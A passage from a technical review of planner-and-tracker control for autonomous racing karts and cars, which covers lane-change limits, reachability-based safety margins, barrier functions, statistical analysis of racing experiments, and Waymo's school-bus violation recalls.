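Any weighted average gives the balanced policy 0.4 and at least one of the others 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights selects it. Jardali and colleagues use a training method based on the Tchebycheff approach, which selects the policy whose largest shortfall from the ideal is smallest. That is the balanced policy, whose largest shortfall is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the other two. The method uses a smooth version of this rule, because a maximum has a sharp corner that makes training harder.

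In simulation, the trained policy mostly chose γ between 0.7 and 0.8 and tended to choose lower values as other cars came closer. This is plausible, since caution has no benefit when a car is in clear space. But the choices also became more variable at short range, so a designer cannot derive a simple rule such as "γ = 0.3 within 10 m" from the policy.

### What each planner can express

The turn-based game suits rules that involve counting. The lane-change limit needs one number in the state and one comparison per action, and a designer can add other rules in the same way. For instance, to require two checkpoints between lane changes, the planner would store the checkpoint of the last change and delete any lane change that comes too soon. The passing-side program has no such count. A designer could add the bounded counter from the road planner of Quirynen and colleagues, but the program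 would then need lane-change variables at every step, and it is fast mainly because it is small.

The game also models an opponent's replies. In the example, Red's block changes what Blue can do, and Blue's move to lane 3 succeeds because Red has no reply left. Jardali and colleagues predict that Red will continue at constant speed, so their planner could respond to the block only at the next update, after Red had moved. However, the game assumes that the rival plays well, so the plan may miss openings left by a rival's mistakes, though the next search, a second later, can use them.

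The passing-side program represents positions more precisely than the game does. Its path can pass 1.5 m or 1.6 m to one side of an opponent, and the program needs no special treatment for an opponent between two lanes. The game has to assign that opponent to one lane or the other, and it checks for collisions only every 10 to 15 m. Narrower lanes would help, but going from three to six would double the number of actions and multiply the number of possible two-kart games by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000.

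The trackers differ as much as the planners. Jardali and colleagues' MPC checks distances at every predicted step, so their planner's path can be rough. Thakkar and colleagues' two trackers use costs or penalties instead of explicit constraints, so whether a kart obeys the lane-change limit on the track depends on how closely it follows the plan and whether the plan is still current.

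## Keeping the tracker inside what the plan allows

A lane-change limit applies to the path a kart drives, but the planner of Thakkar and colleagues checks it only on a list of waypoints. They assume that a tracker "generally passing the target waypoints within reasonable error" will stay within the set of paths the plan covers, and so obey the rules without checking them. This assumption can fail even when the tracker hits every waypoint exactly.

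### How a legal plan leads to an illegal path

The planner counts lane changes by comparing the kart's lane at consecutive checkpoints, so a move from lane 1 to lane 3 counts as one change. The kart has to drive through lane 2 on the way, so a count taken every 20 ms rises by two. A kart can also swerve around a rival between two checkpoints and return to its lane, which adds two to the 20 ms count but leaves the planner's count unchanged.

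Plans also go out of date, because the kart covers up to 15 m between one plan and the next. Suppose L = 1 and a kart is in lane 2, with its one lane change unused, when a search begins. During the search, the tracker follows the previous plan and moves the kart to lane 1. The new plan starts and stays in lane 2, so it contains no lane changes, but the kart must make a second change to follow it. A tracker that follows plans more closely will make that change sooner.

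The planner's motion model can also accept moves the kart cannot make, because it tests sideways grip only in curves. On a straight, it accepts a move across two 3 m lanes between checkpoints 12 m apart, but a kart at 15 m/s with 1.5 g of grip needs about 19 m (1.3 s) to shift 6 m sideways and straighten up. More detailed models also have limits. Gratzer, Broger and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Layer MPC Architecture for Efficient Mixed-Integer-Informed Obstacle Avoidance in Real-Time*, use a common car model that ignores tyre slip, and they cite evidence that it is accurate up to a sideways acceleration of about 4 m/s² on a dry road. The karts corner at more than three times that. Jardali and colleagues use the same kind of model in both their tracker and their simulator, so their simulated races would reveal little of this error.

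Finally, a rival may do something the planner did not predict, such as braking hard, and the tracker may then have to leave the planned lane.

Thakkar and colleagues tested their assumption by measuring how far each kart was from its planned lane position as it passed each checkpoint. The end-to-end policy follows no plan, so they ran the planner in the background for comparison.

| Driver | Average distance from the planned position | Illegal lane changes per race |
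|---|---|---|
| End-to-end policy | 2.22 m | 1.92 |
| Planner with learned tracker | 1.26 m | 0.17 |
| Planner with game-solving tracker | 0.45 m | 1.14 |

Both two-layer drivers broke the limit less often than the end-to-end policy, which partly supports the assumption. But the game-solving tracker made nearly seven times as many illegal lane changes as the learned one, even though it followed the plan almost three times as closely. The researchers attribute this to out-of-date plans. The result shows that close tracking does not guarantee legal driving, but it does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the learned tracker was also trained with a small penalty for illegal changes.

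### Margins for tracking error

If the car's distance from its planned path has a known upper limit, the planner can keep the path at least that far from anything the car must not touch. An average, like those in the table, does not provide such a limit. In *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2020) obtain one through reachability analysis, which computes all the positions a vehicle could reach under stated conditions. Their method, reachability-based trajectory design, steers small robots among fixed obstacles.

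The robot chooses from a simple family of trajectories. For a Segway robot, one speed and one turning rate define each trajectory, k. The work before driving has two steps:

1. The designers simulate the robot following many of these trajectories and fit a curve that lies above all the errors they observe.
2. From that curve they compute a function w(p, k), which is at least 1 whenever a robot following trajectory k could touch the point p, tracking error included.

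While driving, the robot marks points along a slightly enlarged outline of each obstacle, close enough together that it cannot pass between them and reach the obstacle. It then picks the best trajectory for which w(p, k) < 1 at every point. On the real robots, Kousik and colleagues also enlarged each obstacle by 0.1 m in each direction to allow for error in the robots' position estimates.

The size of the margin decides which manoeuvres remain possible. Suppose a kart 1.4 m wide wants to pass an equally wide rival in the middle of a 9 m track. The rival leaves 3.8 m on each side. With a margin of 0.5 m on both sides, the passing kart needs 2.4 m and can go through. With a margin of 1.26 m, the learned tracker's average distance from the plan, it needs 3.92 m and has to stay behind. An upper limit on that tracker's distance from the plan would be larger than the average, so the kart would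 need even more room.

Kousik and colleagues measured this trade-off for an ordinary nonlinear MPC on the simulated Segway (radius 0.38 m) in 1,000 rooms with randomly placed boxes. Some rooms may have had no clear route.

| Distance kept from the robot's centre to obstacles | Reached the goal | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.45 m | 97.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.50 m | 96.0% | 0.4% |
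| 0.65 m | 83.5% | 0% |

The MPC had 10 s to plan each half-second of movement. When it had only half a second to plan, it never reached the goal. The reachability-based method met that deadline, reached the goal in 96.3% of the rooms and never crashed. On a simulated road with a small car, the guarantee made the method slightly less likely to reach the goal. It succeeded in 95.4% of runs, while a planner that samples random paths succeeded in 97.6% but crashed once in 1,000 runs.

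The proof depends on the error curve from the first step, which the designers fitted to simulated runs from a sample of starting conditions. A larger error on the real vehicle would invalidate the proof. The method is also hard to scale up. For the small car, whose model has seven dimensions, one computation used 504 GB of memory, and a more accurate version did not fit in 3.5 TB, so the researchers split the problem into smaller ones. Tracking error grows with speed, and they computed 42 separate sets for a car that never exceeded 2 m/s. A racing car near the limit of grip would have larger and less regular errors.

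### Running a slow optimiser beside a fast one

A margin allows for tracking error, but not for an obstacle that appears after the plan is made. The tracker can check for collisions itself, using the newest predictions. Gratzer and colleagues do this for a road car, with a control period of 50 ms, while the slow planner runs in parallel.

Both layers are MPCs with the same car model and a similar cost function. The slow optimiser is an MIQP. Like the road planner of Quirynen and colleagues, it uses binary variables to choose which side of each polygonal obstacle the car stays on at each step. The fast optimiser takes the chosen sides as given and solves only a quadratic program.

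Whenever the slow optimiser (the MIQP) finishes, the controller shifts its solution to allow for the delay, and the fast optimiser then adopts its faces. If the MIQP started at step 3 and finished at step 5, the face it chose for two steps ahead applies at step 5. If an obstacle appears that the MIQP has not yet considered, a simple rule picks the face most directly across the car's path, so the car usually stays behind the obstacle.

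In a simulated left turn through dense traffic, the MIQP usually finished within one control period but took up to 408 ms, or about eight periods. The fast optimiser took 10 ms on average and at most 41 ms. In another test, Gratzer and colleagues switched off the slow optimiser and made an obstacle appear 10 m ahead. The car braked and stopped 0.4 m short of it. The slowest solve in that test took 47 ms excluding overhead, which leaves only 3 ms of a 50 ms period for overhead and would be far too slow for a 20 ms period.

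At each step, their controller also checks every available plan, including a very cautious fail-safe one, against the newest predictions. It discards plans that violate the constraints and applies the remaining one with the lowest objective value. A plan that arrives late must therefore be safe under the newest predictions as well as those the optimiser started with. The scheme relies on the predictions, which the researchers take as given, and on their assumption that the fail-safe plan is always collision-free.

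### Carrying lane changes back to the planner

Neither of these remedies counts lane changes. The planner of Thakkar and colleagues does copy the count from the kart's state at the start of each search, which picks up unplanned changes made by the tracker. However, it can pick them up as much as a second late, and the search does not account for changes made while it is running.

The planner could instead start its search from the state it expects the kart to be in when the search ends. Kousik and colleagues plan from the robot's predicted position half a second ahead. A racing version would also predict the lane and the count. In the earlier example, the search would start from lane 1 with a count of 1, and the planner would delete every action that leaves lane 1 before the end of the straight.

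The kart may still not do what the planner expects, so the controller should also test each new plan when it arrives:

changes made on this straight + changes needed to join the plan + changes within the plan ≤ L.

In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the controller would reject the plan and stay in lane 1. The test works only if every count includes each lane line the kart crosses, so a move from lane 1 to lane 3 counts as two.

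Measurement error makes line crossings harder to count. If the position estimate wavers by 0.1 m, a kart driving along a lane line may seem to cross it many times. The software could ignore a crossing until the kart is, say, 0.2 m past the line, but it would then miss brief crossings that a race official might count. It is safer to keep the kart well away from the lines unless it is changing lanes.

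### Keeping a backup manoeuvre

Sometimes the planner finds no acceptable plan in time. Kousik and colleagues prepare for this by making every trajectory long enough for the robot to stop within the area it has already found to be clear. Their Segway drives at up to 1.25 m/s, plans every 0.5 s and needs at most 0.625 m to stop. It travels 0.625 m while the next search runs, so each trajectory has to cover 1.25 m, which is one second of driving. The robot must also see far enough ahead:

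distance seen ≥ (T + τ) × v + 2ε,

where T is the length of a trajectory in seconds, τ the time between plans, v the top speed and ε the largest error in the position estimate. For the Segway this comes to about 2.2 m.

A kart at 15 m/s needs almost 19 m to stop. If it plans once a second, each plan must cover about 34 m, and the kart must see about 49 m ahead, even with a perfect position estimate. If it plans ten times a second, it needs to see only about 22 m ahead.

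This proof covers fixed obstacles only. Where other drivers are moving, a backup has to allow for what they might do.

### A last check on each command

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) builds a check of this kind into the tracker of a full-size car. The car's planner runs at about 3 Hz and its tracker, an MPC, at 100 Hz. A calculation done before the car drives gives a value V for each combination of the two cars' relative position and motion. V is positive if the car can avoid a collision whatever the other driver does.

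On the road, the tracker looks up V at every step. While V is comfortably positive, the tracker simply follows the plan. When V drops to a small threshold, the tracker adds one more constraint to its optimisation problem:

the smallest value of ∇V · f(x, u, d), over every command d that the other driver could give, must be at least 0.

Here x is the relative state of the two cars, u is the car's own command, f gives the rate at which x changes, and ∇V is the gradient of V. The constraint allows only commands that keep V from falling, whatever the other driver does.

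For one car directly behind another, with no room to steer, a simple version of V is the gap plus the leader's stopping distance minus the follower's. Suppose the follower drives at 20 m/s and the leader at 15 m/s, and both can brake at 6 m/s². Their stopping distances are 33.3 m and 18.8 m, so the follower needs a gap of at least 14.6 m. A controller that assumed the leader would hold its speed would require only 2.1 m, the amount the gap shrinks while the follower slows by 5 m/s. At equal speeds, the required gap is close to zero apart from an allowance for reaction time. Under this rule, a driver can therefore follow closely at a matched speed but has to pull out early when approaching fast.

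Earlier systems often switched to a separate emergency controller near danger, and that controller ignored the plan. Leung and colleagues tested their method with two cars that started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance. It was safer than the tracker alone, and about as safe as switching but smoother. The car using it avoided collisions even when the other car drove dangerously.

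The stored values assume that the other car has no more power or grip than the first. They cover only one other car, and computing them becomes much harder with each variable added to the state. Handling several rivals would need either a much larger computation or a separate constraint for each, and those constraints could conflict. The tracker also uses a linear approximation of the constraint to solve the problem in 10 ms, which may allow slightly unsafe commands.

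### Slack and the conditions of the proof

Extra constraints like these can leave the tracker without a solution, so designers usually add slack variables. Gratzer and colleagues soften every limit on the car's state except the ban on reversing, and Jardali and colleagues soften the barrier condition and every nonlinear constraint in their tracker. The car can then still brake as hard as possible when a collision is unavoidable.

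The form of the penalty on slack affects whether the car cuts into its safety margin when it doesn't have to. Suppose driving a metre closer to a rival lowers the total that the optimiser minimises by 2 points. If the penalty is 10 points per metre of slack, the optimiser uses none while a legal path exists. If the penalty is 10s² points for s metres of slack, using that slack changes the total by 10s² − 2s, which is lowest at s = 0.1. The car would then cut 10 cm into its margin on every pass just to gain speed. Gratzer and colleagues use a penalty proportional to the slack.

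Jardali and colleagues' safety proof holds only if the car starts outside the opponents' safety zones, the car model and the predictions are correct, and every slack variable stays at zero. In simulation, 67 of 100 runs lasted the full 200 s without a collision or a departure from the track. In each of the other 33, at least one of the proof's conditions failed or the car broke its softened track limits. The paper does not report how often slack was used, so readers cannot tell which failure was most common.

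A designer can also use slack as an alarm. The controller could record every step with non-zero slack and switch to a backup manoeuvre if the slack persists.

### Rules that a distance cannot express

Jardali and colleagues draw an ellipse around each opponent and make it longer when the car is closing in faster. Their control barrier function measures how far the car is outside the ellipse. The function does not depend on what the cars did earlier, so it cannot enforce the lane-change limit, a minimum delay between changes or the right-of-way rule of Prignoli and colleagues.

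Building a barrier function from the count does not help much. Let h = L − n, where n is the number of changes made and L is the number permitted. The last permitted change takes h from 1 to 0. The barrier condition allows this only if γ = 1, which reduces the condition to n ≤ L, so the controller still needs a counter.

Once a kart has no lane changes left, the tracker can enforce the limit as a distance constraint by treating the lines of the kart's lane as track edges until the straight ends. In a 3 m lane with a 0.5 m margin for tracking error, the kart's planned path must then stay within 1 m of the lane's centre. The margin has to grow gradually, because a kart that has just made its last change is still right beside the line. The counter also has to run at the tracker's rate, since a kart could cross a second line long before the next plan arrives.

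The designer can add a slack variable to the lane-line constraints, with a much smaller penalty than a collision, so that the tracker can leave the lane when that is the only way to avoid a stopped kart. The lane-change limit is then no longer a hard constraint.

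## Testing the finished controller

A tracker that may leave its lane in an emergency will sometimes break the lane-change limit, and the only way to find out how often is to race the finished controller and count the violations. Thakkar and colleagues did this in 2022. Their experiment directly tests the case for two layers because every design drove the same karts on the same tracks under the same rules.

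### A thousand kart races

The five controllers were the tree-search planner with the learned tracker, the same planner with the game-solving tracker, a learned tracker and a game-solving tracker that each followed a fixed racing line, and the end-to-end policy. Each pair raced 50 times on an oval and 50 times on the more complex track, for a total of 1,000 races, 400 per controller. The karts were identical, each controller had its opponent's exact state, and the two swapped starting lanes from race to race. The learned trackers and the end-to-end policy had been trained only on ovals. In the table, each column of wins is out of 200.

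| Controller | Wins, oval | Wins, complex track | At-fault collisions per race | Illegal lane changes per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, learned tracker | 191 | 172 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Planner, game-solving tracker | 73 | 128 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Fixed line, learned tracker | 129 | 74 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Fixed line, game-solving tracker | 37 | 46 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| End-to-end policy | 70 | 71 | 1.32 | 1.92 |

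The win counts are taken from the results for each track because the paper's combined table adds up two rows incorrectly. It lists 169 wins instead of 201 for the planner with the game-solving tracker, and 99 instead of 83 for the fixed-line version of that tracker. Nine races on the complex track had no winner because neither kart finished.

The planner with the learned tracker won 363 of its 400 races, or 91%. Its closest contest was on the complex track, where it beat the planner with the game-solving tracker by 30 races to 20. Two equally good controllers would split 50 races at least that unevenly about one time in five, so this result does not show which tracker is better on an unfamiliar track.

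The winning controller averaged 0.8 rule violations per race, about a quarter of the end-to-end policy's 3.2. Between about 11% and 17% of its races included an illegal lane change, although the planner treats the rule against this as absolute. The upper bound follows from the average of 0.17 illegal lane changes per race. The lower bound, 0.17²/(0.17² + 0.496²), also uses the published standard deviation of 0.496, which limits how far the violations can be concentrated in a few races.

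The planner also accounts for less of the improvement than the comparison with the end-to-end policy suggests. A learned tracker that followed a fixed line made 0.20 illegal lane changes per race, and adding the planner reduced this to 0.17, a difference smaller than its standard error of 0.04. Nearly all the improvement over the end-to-end policy came from giving the network a line to follow, since a driver on a fixed line has little reason to weave. The planner did improve racing and collision avoidance. With it, the learned tracker caused 0.64 collisions per race instead of 1.15, a difference of almost six standard errors, and won 363 races instead of 203.

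The results also depend heavily on the track:

| Controller | Illegal lane changes per race, oval | Illegal lane changes per race, complex track |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, learned tracker | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Planner, game-solving tracker | 2.17 | 0.11 |
| Fixed line, learned tracker | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Fixed line, game-solving tracker | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| End-to-end policy | 3.31 | 0.53 |

The end-to-end policy did worst on the oval, the kind of track where it had trained, but the difference between tracks is even larger for the planner with the game-solving tracker, which involves no training. That supports the idea that the oval offers more chances to break the rule, although this tracker's out-of-date plans may add to the effect. Tests on the complex track alone would have suggested that the two trackers followed the rule equally well, so a rule needs testing where it is easiest to break.

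The game-solving tracker on a fixed line, which had no tactical planner, was the safest controller, with 0.54 violations per race. It was also the slowest in practice, with 83 wins, and the end-to-end policy beat it in 95 of 100 races. The tracker tends to concede close fights, which avoids collisions but loses places. A low violation count means little without the number of wins, since a kart that never left the grid would have no violations.

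Win counts mean little without violation counts, because the experiment records the two separately and a driver who wins with an illegal block keeps the win. If the test added time penalties or took wins away, as a race steward would, it would measure legal speed directly.

The safety score gives collisions and illegal lane changes equal weight, so the learned tracker on a fixed line (1.35) looks safer than the planner with the game-solving tracker (1.80). The order reverses if a collision counts more than about twice as much as an illegal lane change. It is better to report collisions and illegal lane changes separately and let readers choose the weights.

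The averages cover 1,940 of the 2,000 drives, apparently because they leave out karts that did not finish. All 60 missing drives were on the complex track. If some of those karts crashed, the true collision rates are a little higher than reported.

### Four karts and a stronger baseline

In the team-racing paper, Thakkar and colleagues raced two karts from one team against two from another. Each pair of teams met 48 times on each track, rotating through all six ways of sharing the four starting places. Karts earned 10, 7.5, 6 and 4 points for finishing first to fourth, so a team could earn at most 17.5 points per race. Each team raced 384 times in total.

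| Team | Wins | Points per race | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, learned tracker | 254 | 14.93 | 1.61 |
| End-to-end policy | 224 | 13.20 | 1.67 |
| Fixed line, learned tracker | 175 | 13.51 | 2.14 |
| Planner, game-solving tracker | 175 | 12.89 | 1.91 |
| Fixed line, game-solving tracker | 132 | 12.56 | 1.78 |

The planner with the learned tracker again came first, and its lead in points suggests that its two karts worked together. But the end-to-end policy had only 4% more violations than the planner, compared with four times as many in the two-kart races. The paper gives no spread for these totals. If the scores varied as much as they did in the two-kart races, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.16, well above the gap of 0.06.

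The fixed line also lost its advantage when two karts on one team followed it, though it is a good way to obey a lane rule when there is little traffic. The learned trackers often hit their own team-mates and finished with the worst safety score of the five.

It is hard to say why the end-to-end policy caught up, because both the race and the policy had changed. The policy's network had 256 units in each layer instead of 128, and it trained with an algorithm that shares rewards between team-mates. It also drove closer to the route the planner would have chosen, an average of 1.6 m away instead of 2.2 m. If the changes to the policy improved its driving, part of the gap in 2022 came from a weak baseline. The end-to-end policy won slightly more races than the planner on the oval, and the planner's overall lead came from the complex track.

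Comparisons between controllers are often unfair. Every learned driver here had equal training, which can favour a tracker because following waypoints is easier to learn. Teams also tend to spend more time adjusting their own method than its rivals.

A fair comparison would give every method the same number of attempts at choosing reward weights and other settings, using tracks that do not appear in the final test. It would also train each policy several times from different random starting points, because 400 races with one trained network measure only how that network drives, and another training run could have turned out differently. Reiter and colleagues took a step in this direction by searching extensively for good settings for their comparison policy.

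### Small samples in the overtaking study

Jardali and colleagues tested their overtaking controller on an easier task than the karts faced, with slower opponents and no lane-change limit. The simulated car, modelled on the Dallara AV-21 used in full-size autonomous racing, had to drive for 200 s without hitting an opponent or leaving the track. They compared the learned policy, which adjusts the barrier's decay parameter γ, with six fixed values of γ. Each version drove 25 runs on each of four circuits, five at each of five opponent speeds. The learned policy had trained only at Laguna Seca. The table gives the number of successful runs.

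| Setting | Indianapolis | Kentucky | Laguna Seca | Monza | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned γ | 18 | 12 | 19 | 18 | 67 |
| γ = 0.05 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| γ = 0.15 | 11 | 10 | 17 | 15 | 53 |
| γ = 0.30 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| γ = 0.50 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| γ = 0.70 | 17 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 57 |
| γ = 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The most cautious setting, 0.05, failed as badly as the most aggressive one, probably because it often forces the optimiser to rely on slack.

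The advantage of the learned policy is less certain. Its success rate of 67% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 76%, and the interval for the two best fixed values, at 58%, is 48% to 67%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.67 × 0.33/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.068,

so the gain of 9 percentage points could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 22. Detecting a true gain of 9 points four times out of five would take about 450 runs per setting.

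On the three circuits where the policy had not trained, it succeeded in 48 of 75 runs, and a fixed γ of 0.50 succeeded in 46. Choosing the best fixed γ for each circuit would have given 69 successes in all, but that figure is optimistic because the values are chosen after seeing the results. On this evidence, the practical gain from learning is that one policy does about as well as tuning γ separately for each circuit.

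Counting failures per overtake gives a slightly better picture than the success rate, which treats a run with two overtakes like a run with forty. The learned policy made 1,633 overtakes and failed 33 times, or once in 49. With the three middle fixed values, the car failed about once in 34. One failure in 49 overtakes is still far from what a hard constraint requires.

The researchers then removed only the planner that chooses the passing side. At Laguna Seca, the success rate fell from 60% to 10% with γ fixed at 0.5, and from 50% to 20% with the learned γ. They do not state the number of runs, but it can be worked out from the driving times and success rates. If 60% of the runs lasted the full 200 s, the total driving time was at least 120 s times the number of runs. The reported total was 1,634 s, so there were at most 13 runs, and a success rate of exactly 10% is then possible only with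 ten.

The controller succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with the planner and 3 of 20 without it. The samples are small, but if the planner made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur in about 1 in 100 such experiments. The effect also fits the tracker's tendency to stay on the side where its path started.

The same ten-run tests also show how much results from small samples can vary. The fixed value of 0.5 succeeded six times and the learned policy five times. In the 25-run tests on the same circuit, the learned policy succeeded 19 times and the fixed value 12 times. The test conditions may have differed, but chance could explain much of the reversal.

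### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller finishes a test with no violations at all. If the true chance of a violation in each run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. After 100 clean races, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that fewer than 1% of races contain a violation takes 300 clean races, and showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 do takes 3,000. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the 300 races would have to become roughly 470.

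The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions the car will meet. Repeating one start position 300 times against the same predictable opponent is closer to a single test. It also helps to count opportunities to break the rule instead of races, because laps without such an opportunity provide no evidence about the limit. For the lane-change limit, an opportunity might be a straight on which the kart has used up its changes and a rival is attacking.

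Any change to the software also restarts the count of clean races. If an engineer finds one violation in 300 races and fixes its cause, the other 299 were run with the old version, and the new version may cause violations in some of them.

### Small cars and full-size ones

Hardware tests have been much shorter than the simulations. Jardali and colleagues ran their planner and tracker on one small car from F1TENTH, a platform for scaled autonomous racing, because they had limited indoor space. The opponent was virtual. The run shows that the optimisers keep up with a real car's sensors and motors, but it does not test whether the car can locate an opponent with its sensors or respond when one swerves unexpectedly into a gap. They also kept γ fixed, so the run did not use the learned part of the controller. They present the run as a demonstration and give no success rate.

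In the 200 s robot-car run of Quirynen and colleagues, the car changed lanes only in the permitted loop and drove among two other small, real cars. The planner predicted that both would hold their speed. This was often wrong, because they stopped at the crossing for at least three seconds and queued behind each other, but the planner coped by replanning.

The 200 s run is useful evidence that the two layers work together on a real vehicle, but very weak evidence about how often the controller breaks a rule. There were no violations, which by the 3/n formula is consistent with a true rate of up to one every 67 s. The car aimed for 0.4 m/s, so it covered at most 80 m. A motion-capture system supplied the position of every vehicle, so perception errors played no part.

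The Munich team won a race between full-size cars in Abu Dhabi in 2024 using software with a planner above a tracker. One win is little evidence of how often the software violates constraints, and the team's planner differs in design from the tree search. Jardali and colleagues leave full-size racing to future work. Thakkar and colleagues suggest testing their approach at speeds above the karts' 15 m/s and at the limits of handling.

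### Stopped school buses

Driverless taxis drive far more than the cars in any racing experiment, and in the US they must obey a traffic rule that, like the lane-change limit, is discrete and hard. When a school bus stops, flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers must stop and stay stopped until it has finished. In October 2025 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after one of its cars drove round a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's later request for information, the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm.

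Waymo explained a series of such violations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars stopped, or began to stop, then set off again too early. Their software has a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In some encounters, the software classed the waiting car as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved it on.

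In the terms used for racing, staying put was the hard constraint and keeping out of the way was a preference, but the software put the preference first. Waymo's remedy was to stop it from doing so. The planner's design is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the stopping rule was an explicit constraint, a term in a cost function or something the system had learned, or whether the software has two layers in the sense used here. The case is therefore not evidence for or against splitting the work between layers. It does show that a system can avoid collisions and still break a discrete rule, since Waymo knew of 12 citations from this behaviour and no collisions.

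The feature had been in the software for some time, but the violations began only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A change to one module had altered how the car obeyed an unrelated rule. The fleet had driven more than 160 million km by July 2025, but that distance provided almost no evidence about the new release. Engineers can catch such faults before every release by rerunning staged encounters for each rule, such as a bus that stays stopped for two minutes with traffic building up behind.

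NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about 3.2 million km a week in October 2025. The 12 citations fell within 50 days, so the rate was roughly one per 1.9 million km. Citations miss some violations. Waymo found the first event it linked to the fault, on 22 September, through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation. Distance is also a poor measure of exposure, because most of those kilometres passed no school bus. The number of stopped school buses the cars met would be a much better denominator.

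Waymo finished installing the software fix on 17 November 2025, but the problem continued. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask about a letter with a list of 19 incidents in Austin, Texas, and a request to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus there, for a different reason. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

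A hard constraint would not have prevented this, because it applies only when the software classifies the signals as active. The zone rules in the planner of Quirynen and colleagues have the same limitation. If the system has the wrong information about a stretch of road, the optimiser strictly enforces the wrong rule.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a further query, covering 2,895 cars, to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents that prompted it happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query is not a finding that the fix was inadequate. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

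The 3/n formula gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence in that reply is. In the roughly 32 weeks between the end of March and early November, the cars would have driven about 100 million km at the 2025 pace, so the true rate of citations would be below about one per 34 million km. That is a large improvement on one per 1.9 million km. But schools close for the summer, which removes many of the opportunities for violations, and the bound doesn't cover violations that nobody recorded.

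Other discrete rules have also caused trouble. Earlier in 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it issued two more recalls, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

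An optimiser can easily handle a closed lane or an officer's raised hand once it knows about them, because each amounts to a yes/no variable. The school-bus case in January went wrong before that point, when the car received a wrong answer about the signals. Only Waymo's engineers and the regulator can check whether the freeway and police cases went wrong in perception, the map or the planner.
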